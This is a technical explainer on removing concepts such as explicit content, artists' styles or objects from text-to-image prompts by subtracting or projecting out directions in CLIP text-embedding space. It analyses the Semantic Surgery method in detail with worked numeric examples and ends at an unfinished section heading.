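# Removing a concept from a prompt by subtracting its direction in text-embedding space

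## How a prompt becomes vectors, and what it means for them to be linear

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It has two main parts. The text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. The image generator, usually a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, each guided by the vectors. Developers often want to keep some concept out of the pictures, such as explicit content, a living artist's style or a celebrity's face. They can do this by retraining the model on cleaned data. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts that at more than 150,000 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion, the open model used in much of this research.

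Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and edit the prompt's vectors. This involves computing a vector that stands for the concept, subtracting it from the prompt's vectors, and passing the result to the image generator. The method needs no training, but it assumes that the vectors are roughly linear in the concepts they express. Papers on this subject use "linear" for at least three different claims.

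### From text to vectors

Most of the work on subtraction uses CLIP as its text encoder. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes the task as predicting whether an image and a text snippet belong together. Training adjusted an image encoder and a text encoder jointly so that matching pairs end up with similar vectors. The developers of Stable Diffusion froze the text encoder and trained an image generator on its output.

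*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes how text becomes vectors. A tokeniser splits a prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed dictionary. It adds a start token and an end token, then pads the sequence to a fixed length, which is 77 according to *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021). A lookup table then supplies one vector per token, the same vector wherever the token occurs. Finally, the vectors pass through a transformer, a network of stacked layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes into every vector some of the content of the vectors at other positions, so "bank" after "river" ends up with a different vector from "bank" after "savings".

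The transformer's output is again 77 vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, these are one vector for the start token, n for the tokens of the prompt, one for the end token and d for the padding, with n + d + 2 = 77 (Kim and No, 2026, *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*). This full sequence is the prompt embedding, and Stable Diffusion uses all of it. To compare a text with an image, CLIP itself uses only the vector at the end token, which it multiplies by a matrix to get the pooled embedding. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) writes this step as a single linear projection.

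Token vectors and pooled embeddings are easy to confuse, and a result about one may not hold for the other. Some newer generators use both. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3 combines the token vectors of three encoders with the pooled embeddings of two CLIP models, while FLUX.1 combines the token vectors of T5, a language model, with one pooled CLIP embedding.

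The text vectors influence the image through cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced to this family of generators. Each patch of the half-finished image yields a query vector, and each text vector yields a key and a value. The patch takes in each value in proportion to how well its query matches the corresponding key. *Padding Tone* (2025) distinguishes models by whether their text vectors change during generation. In Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, the text vectors stay fixed, so an edit made at the start holds at every step. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, image and text vectors update each other, so the edited vectors keep changing.

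### How far a concept spreads over the sequence

Removing the dog from a prompt takes more than overwriting the vector at "dog", because self-attention spreads information about the dog to other vectors. CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, and Yu and colleagues point out that it has no mask over the padding. Information about the dog therefore reaches later words, the end token and the padding, but not earlier positions. In "a photo of a dog on a beach", the vectors for "a photo of a" are the same as they would be if the sentence continued with a cat, and the start token has the same vector in every prompt.

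Lu and colleagues replaced the vector at "puppy" with the vector at the end token, and the generator still produced a puppy. This shows that removing the word's own vector is not enough to remove the concept. The test is a little weaker than it looks, though, because the end token's vector summarises the whole prompt, so the replacement also carried information about the puppy.

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) measured how a prompt's content is spread across the encoder's output vectors. They kept a few selected vectors, replaced the rest with vectors from a sequence of pure padding, generated an image, and had a vision-language model judge it. In SDXL-Turbo, a generator that uses CLIP, the end token alone gave an image that matched the prompt in 62% of cases, against 73% for the full prompt embedding. For 55% of the words and phrases tested in that model, no single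 token was enough to produce the object or attribute. In FLUX, whose main encoder is T5, this was true of only 11% of items, and one item's vectors brought another item into the image in only about 11% of 15,950 pairs from the same prompt.

How much information the padding carries is less settled. Kim and No tested 458 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a training image almost exactly. When they blanked the vectors of all the words, the result kept most of the picture's structure. It scored 0.42 against the original picture on a copy-detection scale where they treat 0.5 as a strict threshold for a copy. When they blanked the padding, the score fell to 0.07. Their explanation is that version 1.4 pads prompts with copies of the end token, whose vector is the only one CLIP's training optimises directly, so a short prompt produces dozens of near-copies of its own summary.

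Yu and colleagues masked vectors in ordinary prompts and found instead that the words matter more than the padding. *Padding Tone* found that Stable Diffusion 2 and XL barely use padding. Differences in prompts and model versions probably explain most of the conflict. Memorised prompts are unusual, and Kim and No note that Stable Diffusion 2.1 no longer pads with the end token. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, Kim and No could blank 70% of the padding with almost no loss in the match between text and image.

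Some newer generators can work without the context that self-attention mixes into each token's vector. Spingarn and colleagues replaced each vector with its average over unrelated sentences, keeping only the word's identity and its position in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 still produced images that an automatic judge rated about as highly as those from the full embeddings. The experiment did not test whether that context still affects the image when it is the last remaining trace of a concept. For CLIP-based models, it is safer to edit the whole sequence, as Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *Semantic Surgery*.

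### Why writing "no dogs" does not do the job

Three operations on vectors recur from here on:

- The dot product of a and b, written a·b, is the sum of the products of their matching entries.
- Cosine similarity is a·b divided by the lengths of both vectors; it runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between them.
- Projection, as an edit, removes from a the part that lies along v and leaves a − (a·v / v·v) v, whose dot product with v is zero.

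In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how an instruction to forget a concept changes a prompt's CLIP embedding. For each of ten concepts, they put an instruction such as "Please forget anything about Vincent van Gogh" before a request for a picture of the concept. They then measured the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and that of a plain anchor such as "a photo of" the concept. The instruction lowered the similarity by 0.045 on average. A control prompt that restated the concept without an instruction to forget it ended up about as close to the anchor, so rephrasing alone may explain the drop.

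Deleting words from the prompt showed that the embedding gets its content mainly from the words for the concept. Deleting those words lowered similarity to the anchor by 0.241, while deleting words such as "forget" and "anything" raised it by 0.027. The image results were consistent with this, as image-text similarity changed by an average of −0.0006 over eight images per concept, and the concept's words kept nearly all their cross-attention throughout the process.

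A prompt that asks the generator to forget van Gogh and then to show him is strange, so the result may not show much. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) used more natural sentences in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. They paired prompts such as "a tiger is present in a dense jungle clearing" with versions in which the tiger is absent, generated both images, and had automatic judges score how clearly the target appeared in each. The difference between the two scores is 1 if the negation works perfectly and 0 if it has no effect. Three open generators scored at most 0.038 on roughly 152,000 pairs. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached about 0.09.

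Those figures exaggerate the failure to some degree, because the judges barely register some changes that people notice. The human ratings are the better evidence, and they are bad enough. In images that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image made from negated prompts, the target was still visible 87.3% of the time. The opposite mistake, a target that shows up only when the prompt excludes it, occurred in 3 of 600 cases. Among the open generators, plain "no" and "not" did worse than a word with the negation built in, such as "dirty" for "clean". FLUX.2 takes its vectors from a language model, so the trouble is not peculiar to CLIP, although with such a model the fault may lie in the image generator instead. (All this concerns negation inside an ordinary prompt. The separate "negative prompt" box in many interfaces works by another mechanism.)

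CLIP is trained to match captions to images, which may explain why it handles negation poorly. Captions mostly name what is in the picture, so a text that contains "dog" nearly always belongs with an image of a dog. An encoder can therefore match texts to images very well while giving "no" hardly any weight.

For prompts of the form "A without B", *TNG-CLIP* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion with its original encoder usually includes A but rarely leaves out B. With CoN-CLIP, an encoder retrained on negated text, it leaves out B much more often but also loses A more often. *SpaceVLM* (2025) instead removes the negated concept geometrically from CLIP's pooled embedding. On 107 negated prompts, this raised accuracy by up to 37% over the baselines. The generator in that test, GALIP, takes a single text vector, and the method does not yet extend to the token sequence that Stable Diffusion requires.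 The result is still encouraging for subtraction, because it shows that an encoder that barely responds to the word "no" can represent "dog" consistently enough for arithmetic to remove it.

### Vector arithmetic and three meanings of "linear"

Editing meaning by arithmetic is older than text-to-image models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, which gives each word in a vocabulary one vector, computed from the words that tend to surround it. Pairs of words with the same relationship tend to have similar differences between their vectors, so king − man + woman lands near queen. (The standard test excludes the three input words from the nearest-neighbour search, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is.) In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used this regularity to compute a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he". They then projected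 that direction out of the vectors of words that should be gender-neutral, such as the names of occupations.

Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, but a text encoder's output depends on the whole prompt, so a concept direction has to be measured from a reference point. This is usually the embedding of the empty string, called the empty-prompt embedding. Subtracting it from the embedding of the concept's name gives the concept direction. Some methods instead average the differences between prompts that include the concept and the same prompts without it. To remove the concept from a prompt, the direction is scaled and subtracted from the prompt's embedding.

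For subtracting a concept's direction to work, the vectors must be linear in some sense. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish three properties that earlier work has called linearity. Here φ(z) is the embedding of an input z, and z and z′ are inputs that differ in only one concept, such as "a beach" and "a beach with a dog".

**Linear separability** means that a threshold along some direction distinguishes inputs with the concept from inputs without it. Researchers test for it by training a linear classifier on the embeddings, and the classifier succeeds for many modern models.

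Under the **linear representation hypothesis**, φ(z′) − φ(z) = αv for every such pair, with the same vector v each time. The number α may differ from pair to pair, so adding a dog always moves the embedding in the same direction but possibly by a different distance.

**Additive compositionality** also requires the distance to be the same for every pair, so that φ(z′) − φ(z) = v. The embedding of a combination is then the sum of the vectors for its parts.

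Additive compositionality implies a shared direction, since it is the case where α is always 1. Separability guarantees neither. Suppose embeddings had two coordinates, with "a park" at (0, 0) and "a beach" at (0, 1), and adding a dog moved them to (1, 5) and (1, −4). The first coordinate perfectly separates the prompts with a dog from those without. The average displacement is (1, 0), and subtracting it from the two dog prompts gives (0, 5) and (0, −4). The first coordinate no longer indicates a dog, but both embeddings are five units from those of the dogless prompts they should match, and we can't predict what the generator would produce from them.

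Additivity also does not guarantee separability. If all embeddings lie on one line, and mentioning a dog adds 1 while mentioning a cat adds 3, then prompts with a dog sit at 1 or 4 and prompts without one sit at 0 or 3. No threshold separates the two groups, even though the concepts add exactly. This is an extreme case of entanglement, the overlap between concept directions.

Subtraction requires additive compositionality, at least approximately. If the embedding of a prompt with a dog equals the embedding of the same prompt without it plus v, subtracting v recovers the embedding without the dog. If prompts share only the direction of v and not its length, subtracting a vector of fixed length removes too much from some prompts and too little from others, so the method has to estimate the right length for each. A method that runs on every prompt must also first detect whether the concept is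 present, because a prompt with no dog should stay unchanged. A threshold is enough for this if prompts with and without the concept are separable.

The definitions also don't specify which inputs they must cover. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 image encoders and found that the change from two to three has a consistent direction within each kind of picture they tried, such as dots, raised fingers or handwritten digits. But a direction found in one kind of picture was detectable in another only 47% of the time. They call this fragmented linearity. They measured images, but the same risk exists for text. A direction for "dog" that holds across prompts for photographs may fail in prompts for oil paintings.

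In Stable Diffusion, the arithmetic has to give the right vector at all 77 positions, which is a stricter requirement than additivity of the pooled embedding. The same word can also occupy different positions in different prompts. "Dog" is in the second position in the prompt "dog" and the sixth in "a photo of a dog", so subtracting the first prompt from the second takes the vector for "dog" away from the vector for "a". Subtraction may still work in version 1.4 because of the padding. The last 70 positions are padding in both prompts, and each holds a near-copy of the end token's summary of its prompt.

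## The case for subtraction

The most fully developed method of this kind is Semantic Surgery, which Xiong and colleagues presented with public code at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. They designed it in response to weaknesses in other methods. Methods that alter the generator's weights can remove a concept thoroughly, but they need new computation for each concept and often damage the model's other abilities. Recent methods that leave the weights alone mostly edit selected tokens or intervene during generation. Xiong and colleagues want to remove the target concept from the images completely (completeness) and leave everything else unchanged (locality). They argue that the best way to achieve both is to edit the prompt embedding before generation starts.

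The basic method adds little time to image generation, taking 3.21 seconds per image on an RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 3.11 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. A company running the model can change the list of forbidden concepts from one request to the next. The idea comes from word2vec's analogies and from activation engineering, in which researchers add vectors to a language model's internal activations to change its behaviour.

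### From an analogy to a formula

Write φ for the text encoder. Xiong and colleagues adapt the king-and-queen analogy so that one of its four terms is the empty prompt. With a dog as the target, "a dog on a beach" is to "dog" as "a beach" is to nothing at all:

φ("a dog on a beach") − φ("dog") ≈ φ("a beach") − φ("").

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the embedding we want:

φ("a beach") ≈ φ("a dog on a beach") − (φ("dog") − φ("")).

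The bracket on the right is the concept direction. Some prompts contain no dog, so the formula also needs a factor that turns the subtraction off. This is the presence score, ρ, which should be 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The result is the Semantic Surgery operator:

**new embedding = prompt embedding − presence score × (concept embedding − empty-prompt embedding)**

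Every prompt embedding has some content that doesn't depend on the prompt's words. Subtracting φ("dog") alone would remove this shared baseline along with the concept of a dog. Adding φ(""), the embedding of the empty prompt, restores the baseline.

The analogy with the empty prompt assumes additive compositionality, which means that adding "dog" must move the embedding by the same vector whether the prompt is empty or describes a beach. Xiong and colleagues offer little direct evidence that this holds for CLIP. For its linear structure they cite the original CLIP paper and a 2013 paper on word vectors, which predates CLIP by eight years. They also appeal to the space that CLIP's texts and images share, but that space holds pooled embeddings, and the operator works on token vectors. The derivation therefore gives a condition for subtraction to work without showing that CLIP meets it.

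### Why the edit covers every token

Xiong and colleagues subtract from the full sequence of token vectors, because self-attention also puts information about the dog into other tokens' vectors. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) build on this method in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*. They write the same subtraction for an L × d array, with one row of d numbers for each of the L tokens.

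In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the empty prompt has its end token where the prompt "dog" has its word, so the concept direction differs along the sequence:

- At the start token it is zero, because the two prompts have the same vector there.
- At the next position it is the vector for the word "dog" minus the empty prompt's end-token vector.
- At the other 75 positions it is an end-token or padding vector from "dog" minus a padding vector from the empty prompt.

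The padding holds near-copies of the end token's summary, so the direction is probably about the same at all 75 of those positions, roughly the summary of "dog" minus the summary of an empty prompt.

The operator therefore ignores where "dog" appears in the prompt. In "a dog on a beach", it subtracts nearly the same vector from "beach" as from the padding. This makes sense for the padding, where the summary of the prompt presumably includes the dog. It is less clear why the difference between two summaries should be the right vector to subtract from "beach". A generator with a different padding scheme could respond differently.

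The length of the sequence also raises a question about the presence score, which depends on the cosine between the prompt embedding and the concept direction. Cosine similarity compares two vectors, but here each side is a sequence of 77. Xiong and colleagues write the embedding as a single vector and do not explain how they reduce the sequence to one. The reading closest to their formulas is to join the 77 vectors end to end, which gives

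cosine = Σ eᵢ·vᵢ / (√Σ|eᵢ|² √Σ|vᵢ|²),

where eᵢ and vᵢ are the prompt's vector and the concept direction at position i. For a short prompt, padding would then dominate the score. One could also average the vectors first, average 77 separate cosines, or use the end token alone. These choices give different numbers, so someone who reimplements the method from the paper's formulas would have to recalibrate the thresholds.

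### Estimating whether the concept is present

Xiong and colleagues call this stage the "semantic biopsy". Together with the subtraction, it takes four steps for a single concept:

1. Compute s, the cosine similarity between the prompt embedding and the concept direction.
2. Turn s into a presence score with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1: ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − β)/γ)). The threshold β is the cosine at which ρ equals 0.5, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises. A smaller γ makes it steeper, and they use 0.02 throughout.
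3. Treat the concept as active if ρ is at least 0.5. Otherwise leave the prompt embedding unchanged.
4. If the concept is active, subtract ρ times the concept direction.

With γ at 0.02, most prompts get either no subtraction or almost all of it, because the score rises steeply near the threshold. A prompt exactly at the threshold scores 0.5. If its cosine is 0.02 higher, it scores 0.73, at 0.04 higher it scores 0.88, and at 0.10 higher it scores 0.993. Just below the threshold, step 3 cuts the strength from almost 0.5 to zero.

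Semantic Surgery describes ρ as an estimate of the concept's intensity, but the score mostly indicates whether the concept is present. The sigmoid gives a higher score to a prompt that is more clearly about dogs, without measuring how far the word "dog" moved that prompt's embedding. The method therefore relies on additive compositionality, and a shared direction alone would not be enough.

The exact strength of the subtraction seems to have little effect on simple objects. Xiong and colleagues varied γ from 0.02 to 1.0 while removing ten everyday objects, with β at −0.06, and the results stayed stable. At γ = 1.0 the curve is so flat that ρ cannot exceed 0.74 even for a cosine of 1, and a cosine of 0.3 gives only 0.59. Subtracting little more than half the concept direction apparently removed the objects about as well as subtracting all of it. This makes γ easier to choose, but it also means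 that the success of the object experiments is weak evidence that the presence score has the right value.

The position of the threshold matters much more. In another test, Xiong and colleagues kept β at its usual value for objects, −0.12, and raised the activation level in step 3 from 0.5 to 0.95. On the sigmoid, that is equivalent to raising the cosine threshold by 0.02 × ln 19, or about 0.06. The share of paraphrased prompts whose images still showed the object rose from 6.4% to 24.2%. This change affects only prompts with cosines between −0.12 and −0.06, so at least about 18% of the paraphrases must lie in that band. Xiong and colleagues describe the method as not overly sensitive to the activation level, which is fair for levels from 0.05 to 0.5 but not for higher ones.

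Detection can also fail when a prompt uses a narrower word for the concept. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the target is "mammal" and the prompt is "a poodle running in the park". Semantic Surgery does not recognize the poodle as a mammal, and one appears in the image. On SEE, a benchmark for the side effects of concept removal, they report an average of 29.54 for this kind of evasion, where lower is better. Their extended version looks words up in WordNet, a database that records which concepts are types of others, and lowers the average to 10.02. It keeps the basic subtraction and also adjusts the embedding during generation, but they credit most of the improvement in removal to the better selection of words.

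### Why the threshold can be negative

The thresholds in the paper range from −0.06 to −0.30. A negative cosine usually means two vectors point in somewhat opposite directions, so it seems odd that a prompt with a cosine of −0.05 counts as containing a dog.

The explanation is that the method measures the cosine of the raw prompt embedding, which includes the baseline common to all prompts. Let e be the prompt embedding, e₀ the empty-prompt embedding and v the concept direction. The dot product behind the cosine then has two parts:

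e·v = (e − e₀)·v + e₀·v

The first part depends on what the prompt's words add, while the second is the same for every prompt. The second part is usually negative because v, the concept embedding minus e₀, tends to point away from e₀. It is always negative if the concept embedding and e₀ have the same length but are not identical.

Suppose the empty prompt and "dog" are the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The concept direction is then (−0.2, 0.6), and its cosine with the empty prompt is −0.32, even though an empty prompt neither includes nor excludes dogs. A longer prompt that mentions a dog might have a cosine of −0.05, far above that of the empty prompt. The sign of the cosine alone therefore doesn't show whether a prompt contains the concept, and β only has to fall between the cosines of prompts with the concept and those of prompts without it.

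The offset e₀·v also depends on the concept, which may be one reason Xiong and colleagues use a threshold of −0.12 for everyday objects but −0.06 for explicit content. Subtracting e₀ from the prompt embedding before taking the cosine would remove the offset, but their formula doesn't do this. They instead choose the threshold, β, by comparing the cosines of prompts with and without the concept. The method is "zero-shot" in that it involves no training, but someone still has to collect example prompts and set the threshold.

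### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and real embeddings have tens of thousands of entries. The first coordinate stands for the baseline that all prompts share, the second for dogs and the third for beaches.

| Prompt | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | (1, 0, 0) |
| "dog" | (1, 2, 0) |
| "a dog on a beach" | (1, 1.8, 1.5) |
| "a beach", the true dog-free prompt | (1, 0.1, 1.6) |

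The concept direction is (1, 2, 0) − (1, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 0). Its cosine is 0.71 with "a dog on a beach" and 0.05 with "a beach". In this example, the empty prompt is at right angles to the concept direction, so there is no negative offset and the threshold can be positive. With β at 0.4 and γ at 0.02, the dog prompt gets a presence score of almost exactly 1, and the beach prompt stays unchanged.

Full subtraction gives

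(1, 1.8, 1.5) − (0, 2, 0) = (1, −0.2, 1.5).

The correct answer is (1, 0.1, 1.6), so the error is (0, −0.3, −0.1), which has a length of about 0.32. Before the subtraction, the prompt embedding was 1.70 from the correct answer, so the edit removed more than four fifths of the distance.

The remaining error has two sources, and most of it is overshoot. On its own, the word "dog" moves the embedding by 2 along the dog coordinate, but adding it to the beach prompt moves it by only 1.7, from 0.1 to 1.8. The subtraction still removes 2, which leaves the coordinate at −0.2 instead of 0.1. A presence score of 0.85 would have corrected that coordinate and reduced the total error to 0.1. The sigmoid can't give that score here because it measures whether a dog is present, and this prompt plainly contains one.

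The remaining error of 0.1 is in the beach coordinate, which is 1.6 in the dog-free prompt and 1.5 in the prompt with a dog. Subtracting a multiple of (0, 2, 0) can't change that coordinate. Adding the dog moved the embedding in a slightly different direction from the one we measured, so even the weaker assumption of a shared direction is only approximately true. Whether errors of this size matter depends on the generator, and we can't tell from the text embeddings alone. A dog coordinate of −0.2 might have no visible effect, or it might make the picture look strange.

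### Removing several concepts together

Xiong and colleagues argue that subtracting the directions of two concepts removes too much when the concepts overlap. In their example of a gull and some sparrows, both directions contain whatever the encoder represents about birds in general, so the two subtractions remove the "bird" part twice.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the coordinates are bird, gull, sparrow and pier, measured from the empty prompt. "Gull" is at (2, 1, 0, 0), "sparrows" at (2, 0, 1, 0), and "a gull and sparrows on a pier" at (2.2, 1, 1, 1.5). The bird coordinate is only slightly higher for two kinds of bird than for one. Subtracting the "gull" and "sparrows" directions separately from the full prompt therefore leaves (−1.8, 0, 0, 1.5), where the bird coordinate is far below zero.

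Their solution, called Co-Occurrence Encoding, is to encode the targets as one text, "gull, sparrows". The joint direction is the embedding of this text minus the empty-prompt embedding. If the encoder places the text at (2.2, 1, 1, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 0, 0, 1.5), which is just the pier. The method relies on self-attention to account for the overlap between the two birds, as it does when they appear together in an ordinary prompt.

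Only active concepts go into the joint text, so even with a list of 100 banned celebrities, most requests add only a few names or none. To set the strength of the subtraction, Xiong and colleagues use the highest presence score among the active concepts. This does not quite fit their own definition, under which the joint presence is 1 only if every listed concept is present, which would suggest using the lowest score. Using the highest score favours completeness, since the method then removes a doubtful concept as strongly as a certain one.

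Joint encoding is in tension with the argument for subtraction. If embeddings were exactly additive, the direction for "gull, sparrows" would equal the sum of the directions for "gull" and "sparrows", and the two procedures would give the same result. Joint encoding can therefore help only to the extent that additivity fails. The two are compatible because the argument assumes only approximate additivity, but the approximation is already poor enough for two related birds to need a correction.

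The published evidence for joint encoding is a visual comparison. Xiong and colleagues removed "dog" and "cat" from the prompt "dog and cat playing together". Joint encoding produced an image of children playing together, while separate subtractions produced a muddled image. The example fits the argument, but one prompt cannot show how often the problem occurs or how much joint encoding helps on average. Some such correction is probably most needed for near-synonyms. To remove nudity, Xiong and colleagues target "nude", "naked", "sexual" and "erotic" together. Subtracting each word separately would remove much of the same meaning four times.

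### What the theorems establish

Xiong and colleagues also give formal guarantees of completeness, locality and robustness, meaning stability under small changes to a prompt's wording. The proofs are short, and the guarantees depend almost entirely on the assumptions.

**The presence formula.** Let e′ be the ideal embedding after removal. The formula gives the presence of the concept as

ρ = (e·v − e′·v) / (v·v).

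The formula follows from taking the dot product of both sides of the operator e′ = e − ρv with v and solving for ρ. It is therefore the operator rearranged, and it returns whatever strength was used to compute e′. In the dog example, full subtraction produced (1, −0.2, 1.5), and substituting that for e′ gives (3.6 + 0.4)/4 = 1. Substituting the true dog-free embedding gives (3.6 − 0.2)/4 = 0.85, which is the best strength, but anyone who had that embedding would not need to subtract anything. The authors acknowledge that e′ is unobservable and present the formula as background to the sigmoid.

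A separate theorem covers the sigmoid and assumes linear separability. Suppose nearly all prompts with the concept have cosines above β + ε, and nearly all prompts without it have cosines below β − ε. Setting γ = ε / ln((1 − δ)/δ) then keeps the presence score within δ of the correct 1 or 0 for those prompts. The theorem is correct, but with γ = 0.02, an error of at most 1% requires an ε of about 0.09. In the activation test above, about 18% of the paraphrased object prompts fell within 0.06 of the threshold, so the margin looks too small for paraphrases. The evidence for separability comes from an experiment on generated prompts, which tests detection but not subtraction.

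**Completeness.** The argument bounds the distance between the edited embedding and the true embedding of the concept-free prompt. Part of that distance comes from an inaccurate presence score and is at most δ|v|. The rest, ξ, is the error that remains even when the presence score is right, because embeddings are not exactly additive. In the dog example ξ is 0.32. The authors then assume that moving an embedding by one unit changes the probability of a dog in the image by at most λ. If the true dog-free embedding never produces a dog, the probability after the edit is at most

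λ(ξ + δ|v|),

plus a small allowance for prompts that the presence score misjudges.

The steps follow from the assumptions, but the size of the error ξ is in dispute. Xiong and colleagues assume that it is small and point to how rarely the target appears in their images after removal. This is circular, because the theorem is meant to explain why removal succeeds. It is also weak evidence, because an edited embedding could be far from the correct one and still produce no dog, for instance by producing a ruined picture. The paper reports no direct measurement of the error, which could be made by encoding many pairs of prompts with and without the concept, subtracting the direction from the first embedding in each pair, and computing the distance to the second.

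It gives no value for λ either. If λ were 5 in the dog example, the bound would be about 1.6, and a probability can never exceed 1 anyway. The assumption that a clean embedding never produces the concept fails in one of the authors' own examples, where the prompt "a road" yields trees although the text does not mention them. They treat this as a separate problem, latent concept persistence, and add an optional step that inspects the image. (The formal definition of completeness has a smaller flaw. It counts a failure only when all the target concepts appear in the same image, so a picture with a gull and no sparrows would pass.)

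The locality theorem states that, with high probability, the subtraction causes zero change to every non-target concept. The proof divides prompts into those on which the subtraction is applied and those on which it isn't. If it isn't applied, the embedding is unchanged and so is the image distribution. The guarantee of zero change covers only this case, and the high probability is over prompts that don't contain the target.

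Ordinary requests go through untouched as long as detection works, which is a real advantage over changing the generator's weights, since that can affect every prompt. When Xiong and colleagues removed 100 artistic styles, for instance, general image-quality scores matched the original model's to two decimal places. But this protection comes from the detection step rather than from subtraction, so a filter that returned a black square whenever the presence score crossed the threshold would leave the same prompts untouched.

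For "a dog on a beach", the subtraction should remove the dog and leave the beach. The theorem's only bound for this case is λ times the length of the full concept direction. The authors call the effect negligible because the directions of unrelated concepts are nearly at right angles, but the proof does not establish this. Related concepts are a harder case. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) notes that some other erasure methods suppress "tow truck" when they remove "garbage truck".

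Removing a concept can affect even unrelated objects in the same sentence. When Dai and colleagues used Semantic Surgery to remove "car" from "an image of a yellow car and a green tree", the car disappeared but its colour moved to the tree. The direction for "car" contains no yellow, so subtracting it leaves "yellow" without an object to describe. A person deleting the car from the prompt would delete "yellow" too. On the SEE benchmark, Dai and colleagues found that one measure of this leakage was more than twice as high for Semantic Surgery as for methods that edit the model's weights.

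The robustness claim is that a small change to the prompt embedding causes at most a proportionally small change to the edited embedding. The proof holds only while the set of active concepts stays the same. The authors mention the jumps at the boundary but set them aside, even though they are large. The method subtracts nothing just below β and half the concept direction just above it. In the dog example, two prompts with almost identical embeddings can therefore end up a full unit apart after editing.

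The property would not guarantee resistance to paraphrase even without the jumps. A method that never edited anything would satisfy it and remove no concepts. A paraphrase can also be far from the original in embedding space. One of the test prompts for "airplane" is "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies", and the theorem does not imply that its embedding is close to that of "a photo of an airplane". The method can remove the jetliner only if the presence score detects it and the direction computed from the word "airplane" fits it well enough to cancel it.

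## The case for projection and concept subspaces

Subtraction removes almost the same vector from every prompt, however strongly the prompt expresses the concept. Projection measures how much of the concept direction a prompt contains and removes that amount. People who prefer projection agree that text embeddings have linear structure, but they doubt that one vector of fixed length can capture a concept. Some also replace the single direction with a subspace, the set of all combinations of several directions.

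### Projection on the same numbers

Projecting a concept direction v out of a prompt embedding e leaves e − (e·v / v·v) v. The factor in brackets sets how much of v is subtracted, as the presence score does in Semantic Surgery. The length of v doesn't matter, because doubling v halves the factor.

In the dog example, "a dog on a beach" is (1, 1.8, 1.5) and the concept direction is (0, 2, 0). The projection factor is 3.6/4 = 0.9, so projection gives (1, 0, 1.5). The true dog-free embedding is (1, 0.1, 1.6), so the error is about 0.14, compared with 0.32 for subtraction. Projection is closer because it removes only the 1.8 present in the embedding, while subtraction removes 2. Projection also does less damage when applied by mistake to a prompt without a dog. It would change the embedding of "a beach" by 0.1, while full subtraction would change it by 2.

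Projection sets the coordinate along v to zero, so it gives the right answer only if prompts without the concept have a coordinate of zero there. In CLIP, the empty prompt's coordinate is usually negative. In the earlier example, the empty prompt is (1, 0), "dog" is (0.8, 0.6) and the concept direction is (−0.2, 0.6). Projecting that direction out of the empty prompt gives (0.9, 0.3), which is halfway to "dog". The result is halfway whenever the two embeddings have equal length. Subtracting the empty-prompt embedding before projecting and adding it back afterwards fixes this.

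Several published methods instead project out the concept's own embedding without first subtracting the baseline. In the worked example, projecting the raw vector for "dog", (1, 2, 0), out of "a dog on a beach" gives (0.08, −0.04, 1.5). This removes the baseline along with the dog, and the error rises to 0.94.

Projection does worse than subtraction when the direction carries content that the user wants. Suppose the direction for "dog" is (0, 2, 1) because the encoder associates dogs with beaches. For a prompt with a dog and twice as much beach, (1, 1.8, 3), subtraction takes 1 off the beach coordinate and projection takes 1.32. Projection removes more beach when the prompt contains more of it, because the amount removed depends on the prompt's whole overlap with the direction, including the part that comes from the beach.

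### From one direction to a subspace

To remove several directions together, put them side by side as the columns of a matrix C. The part of e that lies in their subspace is Pe, with

P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ,

and projection leaves e − Pe. If the columns are at right angles and have length 1, P simplifies to CCᵀ. Otherwise the inverse in the middle corrects for the overlap between them.

That correction addresses the problem with the gull and the sparrows. With "gull" at (2, 1, 0, 0), "sparrows" at (2, 0, 1, 0) and the full prompt at (2.2, 1, 1, 1.5), two separate subtractions left the bird coordinate at −1.8. Projecting out the subspace spanned by both concepts gives (−0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 1.5), which is 0.6 from the pier alone.

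Two projections in a row give a different result. Removing "sparrows" and then "gull" leaves (−0.39, 0.78, −0.08, 1.5), at a distance of 0.88. The second projection reintroduces a negative "sparrows" component, and reversing the order would change the result. This only happens when the directions overlap, as those of related concepts usually do.

### Building a subspace for a painter's style

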